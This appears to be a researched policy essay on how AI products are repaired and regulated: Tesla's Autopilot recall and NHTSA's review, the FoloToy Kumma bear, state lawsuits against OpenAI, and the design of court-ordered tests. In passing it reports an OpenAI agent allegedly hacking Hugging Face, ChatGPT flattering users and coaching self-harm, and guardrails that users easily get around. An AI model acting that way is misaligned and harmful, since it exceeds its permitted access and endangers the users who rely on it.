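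These rules cover AI when it is part of a product they already cover. A car's driving software is part of the car, and a talking bear is a toy. Software sold to diagnose disease can be a medical device, which the US Food and Drug Administration has the power to recall. A general-purpose chatbot on a website is none of these, and no American safety agency clearly has the power to recall one. The user who took too much painkiller could not ask an agency to decide whether the new dosage filter was good enough. Even for toys, the CPSC's powers concern death, injury and illness, so they apply more clearly to a bear that tells a child where to find knives than to one that talks about sex.

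### Tesla's two million repairs

The closest precedent for judging a software repair is Tesla's December 2023 recall over Autopilot, which steers the car and adjusts its speed to traffic while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Tesla disagreed with the agency's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024), but it recalled 2,031,220 vehicles and sent them new software.

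NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, lists five changes to Autopilot. The software showed larger warnings on some car models and monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. An optional setting let drivers start the system with one pull of a lever instead of two, and made it clearer when the steering had switched off. Most of these changes affected how the software interacted with drivers rather than how it drove the car, much as a wrapper-level fix leaves the model unchanged.

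Four months later the agency opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. In six, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

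NHTSA also tested the repair. With the camera obscured, its engineers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. They also found that drivers of recalled cars had to turn on the one-pull setting in a menu and could turn it off while driving. A safeguard like that will protect few people. *Designing Technology Remedies* (Chapman, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that most users keep a setting that a company turns on for them and rarely activate one that it leaves off.

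The agency was also concerned that Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new driver monitoring after installing it, and that it had released other updates, meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes, without including them in the recall. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left those updates out, since it had raised related problems with the company before the recall.

Twenty crashes in repaired cars show that the repair did not remove the danger, but how much it helped depends on how far those cars had travelled. If the old software would have led to 40 such crashes over the same distance, the repair probably halved the danger, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 69% for the reduction, but if the old software would have led to 20, the repair made no visible difference. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software, and for any estimate Tesla had made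 of how many crashes the changes would prevent.

By January 2026 Tesla had repaired 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts the cars that received the software and does not measure whether the software works. More than two years after opening the inquiry, the agency does not appear to have published a decision closing it.

NHTSA is examining another Tesla repair. In March 2026, it stepped up an investigation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system (NHTSA, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that ordinary road conditions were impairing its cameras, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency plans to study updated software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired.

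### How far the comparison goes

A chatbot maker that adds a filter is in much the same position as Tesla. It chooses the repair, installs it remotely and can adjust it later without telling anyone. It may also be tempted to measure success by the number of products updated instead of the harm prevented. An investigator could usefully ask NHTSA's questions about a filter: what failure rate the maker predicted, what rate it then measured, which parts a user can switch off and what the maker has changed since.

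In some ways, a chatbot maker has an easier job than a carmaker. An output classifier blocks a reply whether or not the user is paying attention, while a warning in a car works only if the driver responds. A hosted chatbot also needs no recall campaign because every user gets the new filter at once, whereas about 10% of the recalled Teslas still lacked their update at the end of March 2024.

The biggest difference is institutional. NHTSA has a test centre, engineers, a legal power to demand records and a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems. A crash also leaves a wrecked car on a public road, while often only the user and the company have a record of a harmful conversation. Nobody could have counted 20 dangerous painkiller answers after the dosage filter went in unless the maker had searched its own logs. Even with its advantages, NHTSA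 has needed years to judge one repair, and a chatbot company might replace its model several times over the same period.

### The talking bear

The repair of Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a chatbot inside made by the Singapore company FoloToy, took about two weeks. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear had discussed sexual topics with the group's testers and told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags (The New York Times, *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*).

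OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models, and FoloToy stopped selling its Kumma teddy bear. By 28 November the bear was back on sale, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale* (2025). The withdrawal was legally only a pause in sales, although newspapers called it a recall. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* stresses that no regulator required the pause. The company chose when to stop sales, what to repair and when to resume.

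FoloToy's repair was a wrapper-level fix. The company tightened its rules on suitable topics and added safeguards to software that runs on its own servers and that customers cannot change. Stopping sales had not protected children who already had a bear, but the repair could reach those bears through the servers, as long as they were connected to the internet.

PIRG then retested Kumma and found in December that the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy quotes PIRG's description of the bear as "better behaved" and calls this meaningful outside validation. The retest is fair evidence that the company fixed the reported faults. But FoloToy knew it had to fix those subjects, and the bear may still say something dangerous about a subject nobody has tested.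 PIRG also found that safeguards varied in effectiveness across AI toys.

FoloToy says its toys do not by default depend on any one company's language model, because its own software enforces the rules. This helps if a supplier cuts off access, but a filter that works with one model may miss another model's mistakes. FoloToy should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, but nothing in the episode required it to.

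The strongest sanction came from OpenAI, which could cut off FoloToy's bear from its model without a hearing. A supplier can act within a day, long before most agencies could. It can also restore access privately, on terms that parents never see. Futurism's *Bear Market* noted that FoloToy's own suspension was short.

### What the states want from OpenAI

No agency is responsible for chatbots, so American states have gone to court. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the first state suit against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts.

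The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They say that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe even though the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI created a public nuisance by endangering the health of residents generally. Bernard and Hendrix add that some complaints describe ChatGPT's guardrails as easy to get around.

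The suits also cite an incident in which one of OpenAI's AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, which explains why some of the demands go well beyond ChatGPT. The table sorts the main demands, as reported in Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) and Stanciuc's *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (2026).

| Demand | State | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying users' ages, parental controls, limits on harmful features | Nebraska | Wrapper-level |
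| Age checks and informed consent before collecting sensitive data | Iowa | Wrapper-level |
| Changes to how ChatGPT works | The states generally | Wrapper-level or retraining, depending on the wording |
| Deleting residents' data | Iowa | Neither, unless the order also covers models trained on the data |
| No deployment or testing of advanced models outside secure environments without independent verification | Idaho, with a similar demand from Iowa | Withdrawal or delay of some models |
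| No self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values | Some of the states | Withholding models, and a filter would probably not be enough |

None of these demands expressly requires OpenAI to retrain ChatGPT or take it off the market. The complaint that comes closest to addressing the model's weights is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion. A new system prompt might reduce that behavior, but when GPT-4o became too flattering in 2025, OpenAI replaced the model within days. To help someone like the lonely user, a state would do better to ask for a measured reduction in ChatGPT's harmful agreement with users than for a particular fix.

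The demands about advanced models face a different problem. A court order should address the wrong that the state has proved, and a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager is only distantly related to a ban on self-improving models. Iowa has tried to give the ban a closer basis with a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, but a judge could still reasonably think that the legislature should decide whether to ban such models.

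Because the main charge is deception, OpenAI could answer part of it by changing what it tells the public. If it published ChatGPT's failure rate and stopped calling the product safe for teenagers, future parents would have less reason to feel misled, though ChatGPT would be no safer. A better filter would protect future users but would not make past statements true, so the states need an order that covers both the filter and what OpenAI tells the public.

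Iowa is seeking penalties of up to $40,000 per violation, Nebraska $50,000 and Idaho $5,000. If a court counted 10,000 violations in Iowa, the maximum would be $400 million. The total therefore depends heavily on whether courts count each misleading statement, each user who saw it or each harmful conversation as a violation.

OpenAI replies that it has already acted. Fortune (2026) reported that when several states subpoenaed the company in June, it said it had measures in place to protect customers. In October it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections in the model for different ages. It had also launched ChatGPT for Teens in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company said that no system can be perfect and that it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company."

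The point about perfection is right, and the one about the industry is reasonable, since teenagers can easily switch to another chatbot. But OpenAI cannot answer the claim that its safeguards are easy to get around just by listing them. It would have to show how often they fail. Courts in nine states, including Florida, are now considering similar claims, so OpenAI could also win in one state and lose in another. If two judges ordered different safeguards, it would probably have to build the stricter version for everyone or run a separate version of ChatGPT in each of those states.

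### What settlements can add

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and a company can agree to terms that a judge might hesitate to impose. Public examples involving chatbots are scarce, but one is Anthropic's agreement with the music publishers to maintain its lyrics guardrails. Most of the *Garcia* settlement is undisclosed, so it gives other companies and courts little guidance.

The states' 2026 settlement with Meta over young users of Facebook and Instagram is a more likely model for the OpenAI suits. It sets binding protections, but important decisions about how to implement and evaluate them remain, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Litigating Technology Design*. The institute wants the people overseeing the settlement to ask whether risks to young people measurably fall.

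Chapman and colleagues reached similar advice after reviewing nearly 100 court orders and settlements, in fields from tobacco to policing. One of the three organisations behind their study, Tech Justice Law, represents people who are suing chatbot companies, so the proposals favour strong orders. The study still reports which measures have worked badly. Staff training, for instance, is a standard term in American privacy settlements, but Chapman and colleagues found no evidence that it improves a product's design.

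Chapman and colleagues recommend combining changes to the product with tools for users and outside supervision. An independent monitor would inspect internal records, interview employees and supervise audits, on a schedule tied to the company's product releases. Police departments have worked under such monitors, usually at their own expense, but Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that the results have been uneven.

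The best argument for compulsory testing is that companies have a reason not to test. Claimants use a company's internal research to prove that it knew about a danger, so its lawyers may advise it to stop doing that research. An order that requires regular testing removes that choice. Rite Aid, for example, agreed to test any future face recognition system every year. Annual tests would be too infrequent for a chatbot, since OpenAI has replaced its default model after less than six weeks.

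One of their proposals would suit a filter badly. They want companies to exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, so that researchers can compare users with and without the change. This is a good way to find out whether a new video feed keeps teenagers awake, but exempting people from a self-harm filter would leave them unprotected for at least a year. Testers could instead run the old and new versions on the same stored conversations.

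### By method or by result

A judge can order a company to install a particular safeguard or to achieve a particular result. An order of the first kind might require an output classifier for self-harm on every ChatGPT account. The company would know exactly what to do, and anyone with access to the system could check that the classifier is there. But the company could comply with a classifier that misses half the dangerous replies, and the order might keep it from adopting a better safeguard.

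A results-based order would set a maximum failure rate and let the company choose filtering, retraining or both. This suits a technology that changes quickly, and it addresses the harm directly. Such an order is harder to write, however, because American injunctions must describe in reasonable detail what the company has to do, and "make ChatGPT safe for teenagers" would not be enough. Chapman and colleagues warn that orders based on measurement are harder to carry out than simple bans. They think these orders suit attorneys general and regulators better than private claimants, because somebody has to supervise compliance for years.

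A maximum failure rate also means openly accepting some failures. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, has attacked OpenAI's chief executive for saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). "We refuse to accept that," she said. Her position is understandable for a prosecutor, but nobody can run a general-purpose chatbot without any failures. The Amsterdam order against xAI allows none, which works only because xAI can stop editing photographs of people.

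The size of the test matters as much as the limit. Suppose an order allows harmful answers to no more than 1% of ordinary questions from people in distress. A tester could ask 300 new questions and fail the product for a single harmful answer. A chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), but a chatbot with half the allowed failure rate would pass only about 22% of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). A test of 3,000 questions that allows up to 20 harmful answers would be about as strict, since the 1% chatbot would pass about 3.5% of the time, but much fairer, since the 0.5% chatbot would pass about 92% of the time.

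The company should have to repeat the test before releasing each new model and after any major change to the filter or system prompt. But if it updated its model every month, even the 0.5% chatbot would have about a 65% chance of failing at least one of twelve tests by bad luck. The order could count a failure only if the chatbot also failed a second set of 3,000 new questions, which would cut that chance to about 8%. The second set would raise the 1% chatbot's chance of passing any one round only to about 7%.

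The order should also specify what the tests cover. Testers need to try every route to the product, including the phone app and the interface for business customers, and use long conversations as well as single questions. They should write the questions themselves and keep them secret. If the company also sells the model without its filter, the unfiltered model needs its own limit.

Some requirements about method are still worth including. A judge could require the company to keep its present filter running until a replacement passes the test, log every change and report serious failures to the monitor within days. These terms are easy to check and would protect users while the parties argued about the measurements. For a very rare danger, such as help with a nerve agent, the order may have to rely more on requirements about method, because no practical test can establish a low enough failure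 rate.

Finally, the order needs a fallback in case the repair fails. Under American car law, a maker whose repair fails must replace the car or refund the price. A refund means little to the user of a free chatbot, but an earlier model that has already passed the test is a reasonable replacement. If no such model exists, the company could suspend the feature that causes the harm, or suspend the product for the group at risk. A judge would be very reluctant to switch off ChatGPT for everyone, and OpenAI knows it, so that threat alone would not be credible. A court might carry out a narrower threat, such as closing the service to under-18s until it passes the test. The order should state in advance which test would end the suspension, so that the company has a reason to finish the repair and the parties don't need a new lawsuit to settle whether it has.
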